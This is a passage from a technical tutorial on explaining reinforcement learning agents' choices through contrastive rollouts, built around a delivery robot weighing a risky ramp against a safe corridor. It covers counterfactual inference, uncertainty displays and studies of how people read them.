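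It is hard to decide which events count as the same in both branches. In an example from Buffalo and colleagues, an infectious staff member may infect a patient during a clinic appointment. In the other branch, a different staff member takes the appointment. Both branches share the random draw if it is tied to the appointment, but the second branch needs a new one if it is tied to the particular patient and staff member. The program can't determine which is right, because that depends on what the modeller thinks the draw represents.

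The robot's door raises the same issue. If the random draw is named "customer's door on this trip", both branches share it and waiting is always worse by 1 point. If it is named "customer's door at step 7", the robot that waited gets a different draw from the one that arrived at step 6, and it comes out ahead by 3 in a quarter of the pairs. The first name, and with it the result that waiting always loses exactly 1 point, assumes that the door stays as it is for the whole trip. If people keep going in and out, the second name is right, because the robot might really have found the door open by arriving a moment later.

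It is easy to misname events in two ways. If an event's name includes something the action changes, such as the robot's remaining battery, the branches stop sharing the same random draw. If three doors in a building are all named "door", they share one draw and will always be open or shut together.

If an agent picks some of its actions at random, the designer also has to choose whether both branches share those random draws. FLARE shares them, while Kim and colleagues make new draws for each branch.

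### Why data cannot settle what would have happened

The 50% for the creeping robot came from choosing to make it fall when U is below 0.05, a choice that nobody can test. If it fell when U was above 0.95 instead, it would still fall on 5% of its trips, so test crossings would look the same. But a robot that fell at normal speed had a U below 0.1, so under this rule creeping would certainly have saved it. Telling the two rules apart would require sending the same robot over the same ramp at the same moment at both speeds.

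*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows the same thing for more than two outcomes. A simulator can choose an outcome by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into intervals, one for each outcome, and drawing a random number. Reordering the intervals changes the counterfactuals without changing any probability. In one order, a run that ended in outcome 2 would have ended in outcome 3 under the other action, even though that action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before.

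Their Gumbel-max model avoids this odd result. It gives every possible next state s its own noise, G_s, drawn from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. The next state is the one with the highest score:

score of s = log P(s | state, action) + G_s

This reproduces the original probabilities exactly. To infer the noise behind an observed step, the builder can draw many sets of G values and keep those that produce the observed state. The builder then gets the counterfactual by putting the foil's probabilities into the formula with the kept values. For the robot that fell, the model gives creeping a 50% chance of a fall.

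The Gumbel-max model has counterfactual stability, which means the outcome stays the same unless the foil makes some other outcome relatively more likely. This property is sensible, but other models have it too. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows that Gumbel-max becomes the only option under a further assumption from the theory of choice, that each option has a fixed score plus random noise and the one with the highest total is chosen. This is a natural way to describe a language model choosing its next word, but it doesn't obviously describe a wheel losing its grip on a ramp.

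Lorberbom and Maddison (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, propose choosing the model that gives the least variable estimates of an action's effect. This helps with averages, because any model that fits the true probabilities gives the right average difference, and the choice of model affects only the precision. It doesn't help someone who wants to know about one particular fall, because the wrong model can also give a precise estimate.

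### Reporting a range

Instead of picking a model, a builder can find the highest and lowest answers among all the models that fit. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derive formulas for these limits. Let p be the probability of what happened in the real run and q the ordinary probability of some outcome under the foil. With no further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of that outcome lies between these values:

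lowest = max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p)

highest = min(1, q / p)

For the robot that fell, p is 0.1 and q is 0.05, so the probability that creeping would also have led to a fall is between 0 and 50%. The Gumbel-max answer is 50%, the top of that range.

Lally and colleagues narrow the range by assuming counterfactual stability and what they call counterfactual monotonicity. Under monotonicity, seeing an outcome can't make it less likely under the foil, and an outcome that could have happened but didn't can't become more likely. The two assumptions raise the lower limit for the creeping robot to 5%. Gumbel-max can violate monotonicity. In a three-state example, it raises the probability of an outcome from 60% to 65% even though that outcome could have occurred in the real run and didn't. The formulas give exactly 60% with both assumptions and allow anything from 0 to 100% with neither.

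The width of the ranges depends mostly on how random the environment is. In a grid world where moves usually worked, the average width was 0.08 with both assumptions and 0.10 with neither. In a version where moves often failed, the averages were 0.55 and 0.65, which is too wide to support a confident statement about what would have happened.

The researchers also used the limits to search for better actions. They compared the resulting plans with plans based on Gumbel-max, scoring each plan under the least favourable model that fits. In the more random grid world, their plans scored −81 on average and the Gumbel-max plans −230. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the scores were 1,660 and −85. Their method was expected to score higher because it is designed to do well in the worst case, but the size of the gap shows how much a plan can depend on the choice of model.

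More data only partly solves the problem. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) estimates the transition probabilities from recorded runs. In the more predictable grid world, a better policy had an expected return of 333. The average limits on its counterfactual return were 183 and 398 with 10,000 runs, 241 and 389 with a million runs, and 249 and 387 with the exact probabilities. The remaining range comes from not knowing the causal model, so more runs can't remove it.

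This later paper also looks for the fewest action changes that would reliably have led to a good enough return. In one run that ended in a fire, changing one action would have avoided the fire in most cases, but reaching the goal in more than 60% of cases took two changes. Gumbel-max often underestimated how many changes were needed, so a builder who used it to decide how many actions to force in a foil might show a rescue that wouldn't have worked.

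### When the observed run stops mattering

Suppose again that the robot took the corridor, and the manager asks whether it would have fallen on the ramp. In *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) prove that, under Gumbel-max, if the states that could have come next in the real run don't overlap with those that could come next in the foil, the observed run provides no information about that step of the foil. Each possible state has its own noise, so a step along the corridor provides information only about corridor states. The chance of a fall on the ramp therefore stays at 10%, which is the interventional answer even if the builder labels it "counterfactual".

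Lally and colleagues' formulas show that this depends on the model. Suppose the robot's wheels slip harmlessly at the second step on half its trips through the corridor, and that they slipped on this trip. Gumbel-max still gives a 10% chance of a fall on the ramp. But if damp air causes both the slipping and the falls, all the falls happen on the half of trips when the wheels slip, and the chance on this trip was 20%. If the falls happen only on dry days, the chance was zero. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.1, the formulas give the same range, from zero to 20%. If we leave out the customer's door, the expected return of the committed crossing is 5.2 when the chance of a fall is 20% and 17 when it is zero, so the ramp might have been worse or better than the corridor's 14 on this trip.

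A delay of one step can also stop the branches from sharing the same random events. These methods match the noise by time step, so the robot that waited reaches the customer's door when the real robot has already dealt with it. Their possible next states don't overlap, so Gumbel-max draws the door's state again for the robot that waited, and the door is open half the time. If the door stays the same for the whole trip, the builder should include whether it is open or shut in the starting state, even though the robot can't see it, so that both branches begin with the door shut.

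Kazemi and colleagues address the loss of influence by allowing only foils that come back under the influence of the observed run within k steps. A small k keeps the foil close to what happened, and a large k leaves more room for improvement. In one test, an agent on a 4-by-4 grid had entered a dangerous square at the third step. With k at 6 or less, the best permitted foil was no better than the original run, because every path that stayed that close led back to the danger. With k at 7 or more, the agent could reach the goal. The foils that best show how to avoid a bad outcome can therefore be the ones least tied to the observed run. A builder who still wants to show such a foil can mark the step at which the influence ends, since everything after it is only a typical outcome.

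### World models that edit what happened

A learned world model usually offers no list of named events, because its randomness is buried in a neural network. Training it on more ordinary experience doesn't help either. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) asks where a boat would have ended up on a different heading in the same current, and proves that even a perfect model of observed transitions can't determine the answer on its own. It proposes an approximation:

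counterfactual outcome ≈ observed outcome + prediction for the foil − prediction for the fact

The observed outcome includes the effect of the current, and the difference between the two predictions gives the effect of the heading. The method works on a network's internal representations of its observations, but applying the same sum to the robot's returns shows where it can go wrong. On a trip with the door shut, the corridor returned 10. The average predictions are 12 for the corridor and 11 for waiting, so the estimate for waiting is 10 + 11 − 12 = 9, which is exactly right. The average prediction for the committed crossing is 9.3, so its estimate is 10 + 9.3 − 12 = 7.3. No crossing returns 7.3, and with the door shut the robot gets either 13 or −42. The approximation assumes that changing the action has the same effect whatever the luck, which is false when the robot can fall.

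Kim and colleagues train a counterfactual world model that receives the step that happened along with an alternative action, and predicts how the outcome would have differed. They compare this to editing a picture instead of generating a new one. If a simulator is available, it can supply training pairs that share the same noise. If not, they train an ordinary diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image of the next state. They run it backward from the real image to recover the noise, then forward with the other action to produce the counterfactual.

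They tried the second approach on the Chrome browser's dinosaur game, in which the player jumps over or ducks under randomly placed obstacles. When the models had to show a jump instead of standing still, the error in the obstacles was 2.3 for the counterfactual model and 9.6 for the ordinary one, which tended to add new obstacles. Agents trained with the counterfactual model hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for those trained with the ordinary model. The ordinary model's hit rate had a standard deviation of 14.1 percentage points across the 15 training runs, so a few bad runs may account for much of the gap.

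The game is a favourable case because the dinosaur's actions don't affect which obstacles come next. In contextual bandits, which are simpler tasks with one decision at a time, Kim and colleagues also found that their models had the greatest advantage when the environment was hard to predict and the effect of the action was simple. The advantage is smaller for a robot that pushes objects around or meets people who react to it. Kim and colleagues used the models to train agents and didn't test whether the edited runs help people understand a decision.

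### Choosing and labelling the comparison

The right comparison depends on the watcher's question and on what the builder knows about the run:

| Question | Comparison | Random events | Possible caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the robot choose the corridor over waiting? | Interventional | New draws, shared between branches | "Over many simulated trips, the corridor scores 1 point more than waiting." |
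| Would waiting have helped on this trip? | Counterfactual | Known from a log or a saved simulation | "The door was shut on this trip. With the same door, waiting would have cost 1 more point." |
| Would creeping have prevented this fall? | Counterfactual | Inferred from the outcome | "Creeping would have prevented the fall with a probability of at least 50%. The exact figure depends on assumptions that we can't test." |

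A real robot's log may record some events, such as whether a door was shut, but not others, such as how well a wheel gripped. The builder can reasonably fix the recorded events, sample the rest again and list which events are in each group. The caption for the ramp could then be "with the door shut, as it was, and a typical chance of a fall".

A watcher can't tell from the word "counterfactual" alone which comparison they are seeing. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026), for example, uses it for rollouts that start from the agent's history, try different sequences of actions and sample each future afresh. Those are interventional comparisons in the sense used here. A watcher who thought one showed what would have happened that day could blame the robot for not going through a door that was actually closed.

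## Presenting outcomes that vary by chance

After simulating thousands of crossings, the builder still has to decide which of them the watcher sees. Leave out the customer's door again, so that the corridor always returns 14. The committed crossing returns 17 nine times in ten and −42 the tenth time. All the displays below are accurate, but some make the robot look wise and others make it look foolish:

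| Display | What the watcher sees of the crossing | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely path | A delivery, for 17 points | The fall |
| One random rollout | Usually a delivery, occasionally a fall | How typical the rollout is |
| Average | A return of 11.1 | The fall, and the fact that no crossing returns 11.1 |
| Several random rollouts | Mostly deliveries, perhaps a fall | The exact chance of a fall, and sometimes the fall itself |
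| Tree with probabilities | A fork at step 2, marked 90% and 10% | Nothing here, but in longer tasks whatever the builder prunes |
| Distribution of returns | A tall bar at 17 and a short one at −42 | What happened during the runs, and when |
| Selected worst case | A fall, for −42 points | How rare the fall is |

### The most likely path

If the display shows only the most likely outcome of each route, the crossing returns 17 points and the corridor 14, so the robot seems wrong to choose the corridor. The only reason to prefer the corridor is that one crossing in ten goes badly enough to lower the crossing's average to 11.1 points, and the display leaves that outcome out.

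The methods in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* and *TalkToAgent* both follow the most likely transition at each step and build their explanations from the resulting path. In the first paper's example grid world, the agent's moves usually have their intended effect, so the most likely path shows every move working.

The problem gets worse as the task gets longer. Suppose the robot has to cross 20 ramps in a shift, with a 10% chance of falling at each one. The most likely result at every ramp is a safe crossing, so the most likely path has no falls, even though only 12% of shifts are free of them.

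With several agents, even the most likely path may have a low probability. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) summarizes each simulated run of a robot team as a diagram of which robots did which tasks and in what order. It suggests showing a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one. But in its largest search-and-rescue test, with nine robots and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams.

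They also warn against showing each robot's most likely sequence side by side. Suppose robot A uses the ramp while robot B waits on 40% of trips, A takes the corridor while B uses the ramp on 30%, and A takes the corridor while B waits on the other 30%. Overall, A most often takes the corridor and B most often waits. A display that pairs these two actions shows a combination that happens on 30% of trips and omits the most common one.

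### Averages that never happen

The crossing's average return of 11.1 is the right number for judging the robot's choice, even though no single crossing returns 11.1. Averaging states is riskier because the result looks like something that could happen. After three steps, the robot is either at the top of the ramp or lying two-thirds of the way up. Its average position is 97% of the way up, where it never stops, and a picture of the robot at that point would show neither a delivery nor a fall. Similarly, if a robot passed a pillar on the left half the time and on the right half the time, its average path would go through the pillar.

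A builder can avoid this by averaging how often the agent visits each place rather than averaging its positions. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) does this for a simulated taxi. It maps the future states the agent expects after its best action and after its second-best, then subtracts one map from the other. In one case, the maps revealed two different but equally good routes, which the action values alone could not have shown.

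Such a map still doesn't show which places belong to the same run. Its shading also shows how often something happens, not how much it matters. The robot always visits the bottom of the ramp and falls on one crossing in ten, so the fall would be shaded a tenth as heavily as the bottom of the ramp, even though it loses the robot 40 points.

*Explainable robotic systems* (2020) reduces chance to a single number, each action's probability of success, and tests this on a simulated robot whose moves sometimes go wrong. For the delivery robot, the probabilities would be 90% for the committed crossing and 100% for everything else. These figures show that the crossing is risky, but they make going back look as good as taking the corridor. They also leave out how bad a failure is. If the penalty for a fall were 5 points instead of 40, the crossing would return 14.6 on average and beat the corridor,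 but its success rate would still be 90%.

### How many rollouts it takes to see a fall

A builder who shows random rollouts needs enough of them to include the event that matters. If an event has probability p in each rollout, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent rollouts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the fall, p is 0.1. With 28 rollouts the chance of seeing one is 94.8%, and with 29 it is 95.3%, so the builder needs 29 for a 95% chance. For small probabilities, the number needed is close to 3 divided by p:

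| Chance of the event in each rollout | Rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The rollouts have to be independent of each other. Replaying one seed 29 times gives the same crossing 29 times.

Estimating how often an event happens takes more rollouts than seeing it once. To judge the robot's choice, a viewer has to tell a 10% fall rate from 5.1%, the rate at which the two routes would be equally good. A viewer who watched 25 crossings and counted the falls perfectly would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 4.9 points, the difference between the two rates, takes about 144 crossings.

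No one will watch 144 videos, but the builder can simulate thousands of rollouts and show a few. Picking those few at random can misrepresent the risk. If the risk of a fall is 10%, six random crossings contain no fall 53% of the time, and if exactly one of the six ends in a fall, the risk looks like 17%. It's better to choose ten crossings in proportion to the simulated results, with nine deliveries and one fall. The caption should state that the builder chose them this way, so that viewers don't mistake them for ten consecutive trips.

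### Trees and worst cases

A tree suits the crossing well because only one chance event matters. The corridor is a single line ending at 14, and the ramp splits into a 90% line ending at 17 and a 10% line ending at −42. But each further two-way event can double the number of endings, so a tree with ten such events can have up to 1,024.

Builders then have to prune the tree, which can remove the decisive event. Suppose the customer's door is equally likely to be open or shut, and the tree branches on the door before the fall. The fall then appears on two lines, each with a probability of 5%. A rule that removes every line below 6% deletes both, although the fall happens in one crossing in ten. Builders should therefore add up the probabilities of lines that end in the same kind of event before deciding which are too unlikely to show. Merging lines that reach the same state also helps, and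 produces the Markov chain that *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* mentions as the alternative to a single path.

Picking the worst rollout is the opposite mistake to picking the most likely one. A video of the fall makes the robot's choice of the corridor look obviously right. But the same video would also make the corridor look right on the resurfaced ramp, where only 1% of crossings end in a fall and crossing is the better choice. The builder could easily find such a video, since 1,000 simulated crossings would contain about ten falls.

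Almost any action looks terrible if someone searches enough rollouts for a bad one. A fair comparison applies the same rule to both branches, such as showing the worst run out of every 100, and keeps the frequency on screen while the video plays. A worst case without a frequency can show an engineer how the robot fails, but it isn't enough to decide whether to use the ramp.

### How people read samples and summaries

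Most of the evidence on how people read such displays comes from charts and forecasts, so applying it to agents takes some guesswork. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015) compared three ways of showing how much a quantity varies. An error bar marks the range that contains 95% of the values. A violin plot is wider where values are more common. A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one random draw.

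The experiment had 288 participants, 96 for each type of display. They looked at invented measurements of chemicals in vials of seawater and answered questions such as "how often is there more of B than of A?" The animation changed every 0.4 seconds, and people typically watched 89 frames per screen. The average errors were:

| Question | Animated draws | Violin plots | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
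| How often is B larger than A? (four data sets) | 9–13 points | 35–63 points | 38–60 points |
| How often is B the largest of three? | 14 points | 37 points | 36 points |
| What is the average of one widely varying quantity? | 9.6 ppm | 4.2 ppm | 2.1 ppm |

Animated draws were far better than static charts for comparing quantities, but worse for finding the average of a quantity that varied a lot. Their advantage was largest in a data set where two quantities tended to rise and fall together. Each frame of the animation showed both values from the same draw, whereas the static charts showed each quantity separately and didn't show that they were connected.

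The same applies to rollouts that share their random draws. When both branches meet the same customer's door, the corridor always returns 1 point more than waiting, but separate charts of their returns would overlap and hide this. Animated pairs would reveal it, and a chart of the difference would show it at a glance. Hullman and colleagues left difference charts out of their test because they wanted displays that viewers could use to answer many questions. A contrastive explanation makes only one comparison, so its builder has no reason to leave them out.

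A viewer can read the frequencies correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. In an animation of the corridor and the committed crossing, the crossing has the better outcome in nine frames out of ten. The viewer will learn that the crossing is usually better and may decide that the robot was wrong. The question in the experiment was how often one value beats another, but the robot's choice also depends on the size of the difference.

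Animated draws did worse in a later experiment. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, showed 622 people how many points a fantasy sports team might score with and without a new player. People estimated how often the team would do better with the player, then decided whether to pay for the player. Estimates were off by an average of 8.6 percentage points with quantile dotplots, in which each of 20 dots stands for a 5% chance. The average error was 12.4 percentage points with smooth curves, 14.0 with animated draws and 14.8 with intervals.

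The dotplots gave the best estimates but didn't lead to the best decisions in every condition. Marking the average on the charts tended to make decisions slightly worse. Of the 442 people who described their strategy usefully, 62% mentioned how far apart the two distributions were but not how spread out they were.

A quantile dotplot works well for the ramp. It would show 18 dots at 17 and two at −42, next to 20 dots at 14 for the corridor, so the viewer can count the falls and see how bad they are. The builder should probably still state the average returns in words, because the robot uses them to choose and Kale and colleagues found that marking averages introduced a bias of only about 2 percentage points.

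### Reading a range as a definite forecast

People sometimes mistake a picture of possible outcomes for a picture of what will happen. US hurricane forecasts often show a cone that widens with time because forecasters are less sure where the storm will be further ahead. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, tested whether people read the cone as the size of the storm.

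In their first experiment, 179 students saw either the cone or a set of possible storm tracks. Neither display contained information about the storm's size. Some students judged how large the storm would be at an oil rig, and others judged how strong it would be. At the centre of the forecast, students who saw the cone judged the storm to be larger than those who saw the tracks did, by about 0.7 of a step on a nine-step scale. When asked directly, 70% of those who saw the cone agreed that the display showed the hurricane growing, compared with 39% of those who saw the tracks.

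The tracks caused a different error. In a second experiment, 43 students judged which of two oil rigs would suffer more damage. The right answer was always the rig nearer the centre of the forecast. People chose that rig 99.7% of the time when it lay on a track, but only 64.2% of the time when the farther rig did. A third experiment, with 35 students, also let people answer "equal damage". Among the answers that picked a rig, the share for the nearer one fell from almost 100% when it lay on a track to 54.6% when the farther one did.

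The tracks were only a sample of the possible paths, so a rig under one was in no special danger. Padilla and colleagues recommend tracks for judging overall patterns or areas, and advise against them when people care about a particular point.

A map of sampled robot paths could mislead people in the same way. If one of 30 simulated paths runs past a glass cabinet, the cabinet's owner may want the robot stopped, while someone whose desk lies between two paths may feel safe. Giving the percentage of all simulated runs that pass each place would be better. A shaded band around the robot's route has the same problem as the cone, since a watcher might think the robot swerves from side to side.

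Intervals can also mislead by including scores that can't occur or leaving out ones that can. The returns of the committed crossing have a standard deviation of 17.7, so an interval of one standard deviation either side of the average runs from −6.6 to 28.8. It includes scores no crossing can reach and leaves out the fall. An interval covering the middle 50% of crossings is a single point at 17. One covering the middle 95% runs from −42 to 17 and wrongly suggests that the robot could score 0.

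The width of an interval also affects what people do. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which people decided whether to cut off electricity because high winds might start a fire. They were more cautious when the forecast showed a 95% interval than when it showed a 50% interval. People watching the robot might likewise decide differently about the ramp if the builder picked a different interval.

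A small set of well-chosen forecasts may avoid some of these problems. *Striking a Balance* (2024) reports two experiments, with 695 and 389 people, on forecasts of deaths from a disease. One display sorted the forecasts into eight groups by where they ended and showed one from each, so an unusual forecast could form its own group. People who saw these eight guessed closer to the true figure than people who saw every forecast, by about 15 pixels on the chart in the first experiment and 10 in the second. They also rated their surprise at the true figure about 9 points lower out of 100 in both experiments. People who saw violin plots were more surprised.

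The outcomes in four of the five data sets differed from most of the forecasts, which may have favoured a display that keeps unusual forecasts. When the method is used for rollouts, each rollout also needs a label showing how likely its group of outcomes is. The crossing has two groups, and showing one rollout from each makes a fall look as likely as not unless the builder writes "90%" and "10%" beside them.

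Those percentages may also be uncertain. A simulator that has learned from 20 crossings could easily have the fall rate wrong, and a display of 20 dots doesn't show this. In three experiments with 923 people, Fygenson and colleagues added the forecasters' level of confidence to wind forecasts. A written label changed people's decisions about the electricity, and several visual versions had similar effects. A note such as "low confidence: based on 20 real crossings" would probably influence watchers too.

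### Tests with agents

No published experiment appears to compare these displays using contrastive rollouts of the same agent. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested how people interpret the work of an AI agent that analyses data. Different reasonable choices, such as which statistical model to use, led to different answers to the same question. Each of the 48 participants saw a single result for one question and either three or nine results for another. The single result was always the highest or lowest available.

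The researchers measured how far people moved from their original belief towards an extreme result, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way. When people saw several results, they moved 0.28 less and ended up closer to the middle of the results, but they spent about 138 seconds longer on the display and found the task harder. Nine results seemed to help only slightly more than three, though that comparison was too imprecise to be conclusive.

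Only six people named a specific alternative to the agent's choices when asked what they would try next. People who see one successful crossing may be just as unlikely to imagine a fall. Seeing several results didn't prevent every misreading, since four people said they had tried to find the one correct analysis among them.

The results in this experiment varied with the agent's choices, whereas the crossings vary by chance. Nobody could say one analysis was nine times as likely as another, so the study doesn't show how people would weigh a common outcome against a rare one. The single result was also as misleading as possible, so a typical one would presumably have done less harm.

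Boggess and colleagues tested explanations of reinforcement learning agents in two studies. In the first, 20 people answered questions about a team of robots. On average, they got 4.25 out of 6 right when they saw the three most frequent plans with their likelihoods, and 3.1 when they saw separate charts for each robot. But the first display also showed how the robots worked together, so the likelihoods may not explain the higher score. In the second study, 21 people predicted the robots' behaviour better from explanations that included possible conditions, such as "task B may need to be completed", and took no longer to answer. In these explanations, "may" meant that the order of the tasks was unclear, and the better explanations again contained more information about the team.

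### Choosing a display

Until someone runs a direct test, the builder can start from what the watcher wants to know:

| Watcher's question | Display |
|---|---|
| What will the robot probably do? | The most likely path, labelled with its probability |
| Which action comes out ahead more often? | Paired rollouts with shared draws, or a chart of their differences |
| Was this the better choice? | A dotplot of returns for each branch, with the averages in words |
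| What can go wrong? | A video of a failure with its frequency, chosen by the same rule in both branches |
| Could the robot pass this spot? | The percentage of rollouts that pass it |

To find out whether a rare event decides the comparison, the builder should then remove each kind of event from the results and see whether the ranking changes. Without the falls, the original crossing returns 17 and beats the corridor, so the fall is decisive and every display meant to justify the choice has to include it. On the resurfaced ramp, the crossing is better with or without the falls. A watcher may still want to know about those falls, but they don't explain why the crossing has the higher return.

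A display of 20 dots can show a decisive event that happens in at least 1 run in 20, and a display of 100 dots can show one that happens in as few as about 1 in 100. For rarer events, it's better to write out the frequency and offer a separate video of the event, because showing it in proportion would take hundreds of rollouts. The robot falls in 2 crossings out of 20, so its dotplot could have the caption "18 out of 20 crossings arrive three steps sooner and 2 end in a fall. On average, the corridor scores 2.9 points more."

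## Choosing between raw states and summarised outcomes

A caption that only counts early arrivals and falls leaves out nearly everything the simulator recorded, including where the robot was at each step and how far it tilted. A builder could show all of that instead, or cut the comparison down to 14 against 11.1. These are the main options, roughly in order of how much they discard:

| What the builder shows | Corridor | Committed crossing | What disappears |
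|---|---|---|---|
| Video or full states | Six steps of driving | Three steps of driving, or two and a fall | Nothing, but nothing stands out either |
| Selected features | Distance to the customer shrinks for six steps | Distance shrinks for three steps, or stops changing after two | Whatever the builder didn't select, such as tilt |
| Named concepts and events | "In corridor", "delivered" | "On ramp", then "delivered" or "fell" | Anything without a name |
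| Expected future quantities | 6 steps, 1 delivery, 0 falls | 2.9 steps, 0.9 deliveries, 0.1 falls | The order of events, and which ones belong to the same run |
| Reward components | Delivery +20, time −6 | Delivery +18, time −2.9, falls −4 | Whether an event is common or merely costly |
| One number | 14 | 11.1 | The reasons |
| A sentence | "Slower but safe" | "Quicker, but the robot might fall" | The amounts, unless the builder adds them |

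People can read a shorter display faster, but it is only useful if the builder has kept the right things.

### What viewers make of raw rollouts

A video lets viewers decide for themselves what matters, and they can get it wrong. If a cleaning cart happens to be beside the ramp in the simulation, a viewer could reasonably conclude that the robot avoids carts. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2022) similarly argue in *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction* that people shown examples of an agent's behaviour learn something that applies elsewhere only if they interpret those examples correctly.

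Behaviours that occur together are hard to separate on video. One of the simulated cars that Amitai and colleagues trained received its largest reward for driving in the right-hand lane and its second largest for changing lanes. When it moved into the right-hand lane it did both, so the video didn't show which reward explained the move.

An experiment by Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, suggests that people learn little from video alone. The researchers showed 120 people clips of an agent playing the strategy game *StarCraft II*, then asked them to predict its next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so someone who had learned nothing could score 8 out of 16 by answering "I don't know" every time. People who saw only the video averaged 8.53.

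Others also received explanations based on a causal graph. The researchers drew the graph by hand to show which quantities in the game affect which others, and a program learned the strength of each effect from the agent's experience. Each explanation gave only the first and last links of a causal chain. For example, the agent built supply depots to have more of them, because its goal was to destroy more enemy units and buildings. This group averaged 10.90, significantly more than those with video alone. People who received a version with more detail about the agent's actions averaged 10.20, which was not significantly different from the average for the shorter version.

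Showing a few selected features makes a rollout easier to follow, but a poor selection can hide the outcome. On a graph of distance to the customer, a robot that has fallen looks the same as one that has parked. Viewers may also misunderstand why a feature was selected. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tested four kinds of explanation and found that people consistently mistook features that were important to an agent's neural network for the agent's goals. People did best with the two kinds designed to show future outcomes, but still identified the right goal only 53.0% and 34.9% of the time. Displaying the robot's tilt might similarly lead people to think its goal is to stay level.

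### Translating states into concepts and events

A builder can instead translate each simulated step into words. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences*, van der Waa and colleagues do this with two sets of classifiers, programs that learn to recognise something from examples. One set recognises concepts in a state, such as being next to a wall, a trap or a monster. The other estimates how likely an action is to lead to outcomes such as reaching the goal or landing in a trap. The developer labels each outcome as positive or negative so the explanation can present the two kinds differently. The agent still learns from the original states and rewards, so the translation doesn't affect its decisions.

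After simulating and translating both branches, the method subtracts one set of descriptions from the other:

difference = descriptions in the fact branch that do not occur in the foil branch

At the junction, this can remove the reason for the robot's choice. Suppose the vocabulary is "in corridor", "on ramp", "delivered" and "fell". (The paper pairs each outcome with a description of the state, but this example uses single labels for brevity.) Suppose also that the builder collects events from many runs, because the paper's method follows only the most likely path, which never includes a fall. The corridor's set is then {in corridor, delivered} and the crossing's is {on ramp, delivered, fell}. Subtracting the crossing's set from the corridor's leaves {in corridor}. The fall disappears because it happens only in the foil branch.

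Van der Waa and colleagues also offer the symmetric difference, which keeps whatever occurs in exactly one branch. That gives {in corridor, on ramp, fell}, which is much better, but it still drops several things:

- Frequency. The set is the same for the original ramp and the resurfaced one, where the robot ought to cross.
- Duration. A robot that waits before taking the corridor produces the same set as one that leaves at once, so the difference is empty and the lost point disappears.
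- Order. If the robot carries urgent medicine and a letter, delivering the medicine first produces the same set as delivering it last.

The builder can avoid these losses by recording how often each event happens and at which step, and comparing those records.

The classifiers also need to be accurate. Suppose the one for "fell" catches every real fall but also gives a false alarm in 1% of the other states. Over the corridor's six steps, it would report a fall on 5.9% of trips, so the corridor would no longer look safe even though the robot never falls there. It would report a fall on 12.7% of crossings, so the gap between the two routes would shrink from 10 percentage points to less than 7.

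### Letting the data draw the boundaries

A vocabulary reflects the builder's idea of where one kind of situation ends and another begins. Bewley and colleagues find these boundaries automatically by comparing how two or more sets of behaviour move through the possible states. Their algorithm starts with one region that contains every state. It then tries many ways of cutting a region in two and keeps the cut that most improves this score:

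score = divergence − α × (number of regions − 1)

The divergence measures how well someone could identify the behaviour from a single move within or between regions. It is zero if the behaviours look identical. The penalty α keeps the number of regions small, and the algorithm stops when no cut would increase the divergence by more than α.

Bewley and colleagues used the method to compare an agent with itself at different stages of learning. In a maze, two of the first three cuts fell exactly along the walls, because a major change was the agent's ability to get past them. In a simulated moon landing, 8 of the 11 cuts concerned sideways movement. Vertical movement depended mostly on gravity and changed little as the agent learned. The researchers still had to name the regions themselves.

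The same method could compare the two branches of a contrastive rollout, but it would probably miss the fall. Once a cut separates the corridor from the ramp, any move along either route already shows which branch it came from. Separating fallen robots from upright ones would then add nothing to the divergence and would incur the penalty α. The method finds differences between the branches, but they may not be the ones that matter. Bewley and colleagues suggest starting with regions of interest such as goals and penalties, so a builder could give falls their own region from the start.

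### Expected future quantities

Instead of listing events, a builder can estimate how much of each thing will happen. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, train an agent to make such estimates and to base its decisions on them. One part of its network predicts totals for features that people understand, such as fuel use or damage to a base. Another part, the combining function C, turns those predictions into an action value:

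Q(state, action) = C(predicted totals)

The predictions assume that the agent follows its own policy after the first action, so for the committed crossing the builder has to average the totals over rollouts instead.

Lin and colleagues count an explanation as sound if the differences in the totals, each multiplied by a weight, add up to the difference in action value. The robot's combining function is simple, because its weights are just its rewards:

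| Quantity | Corridor | Crossing | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 6 | 2.9 | +3.1 | −1 | −3.1 |
| Deliveries | 1 | 0.9 | +0.1 | +20 | +2 |
| Falls | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −40 | +4 |
| Total | | | | | +2.9 |

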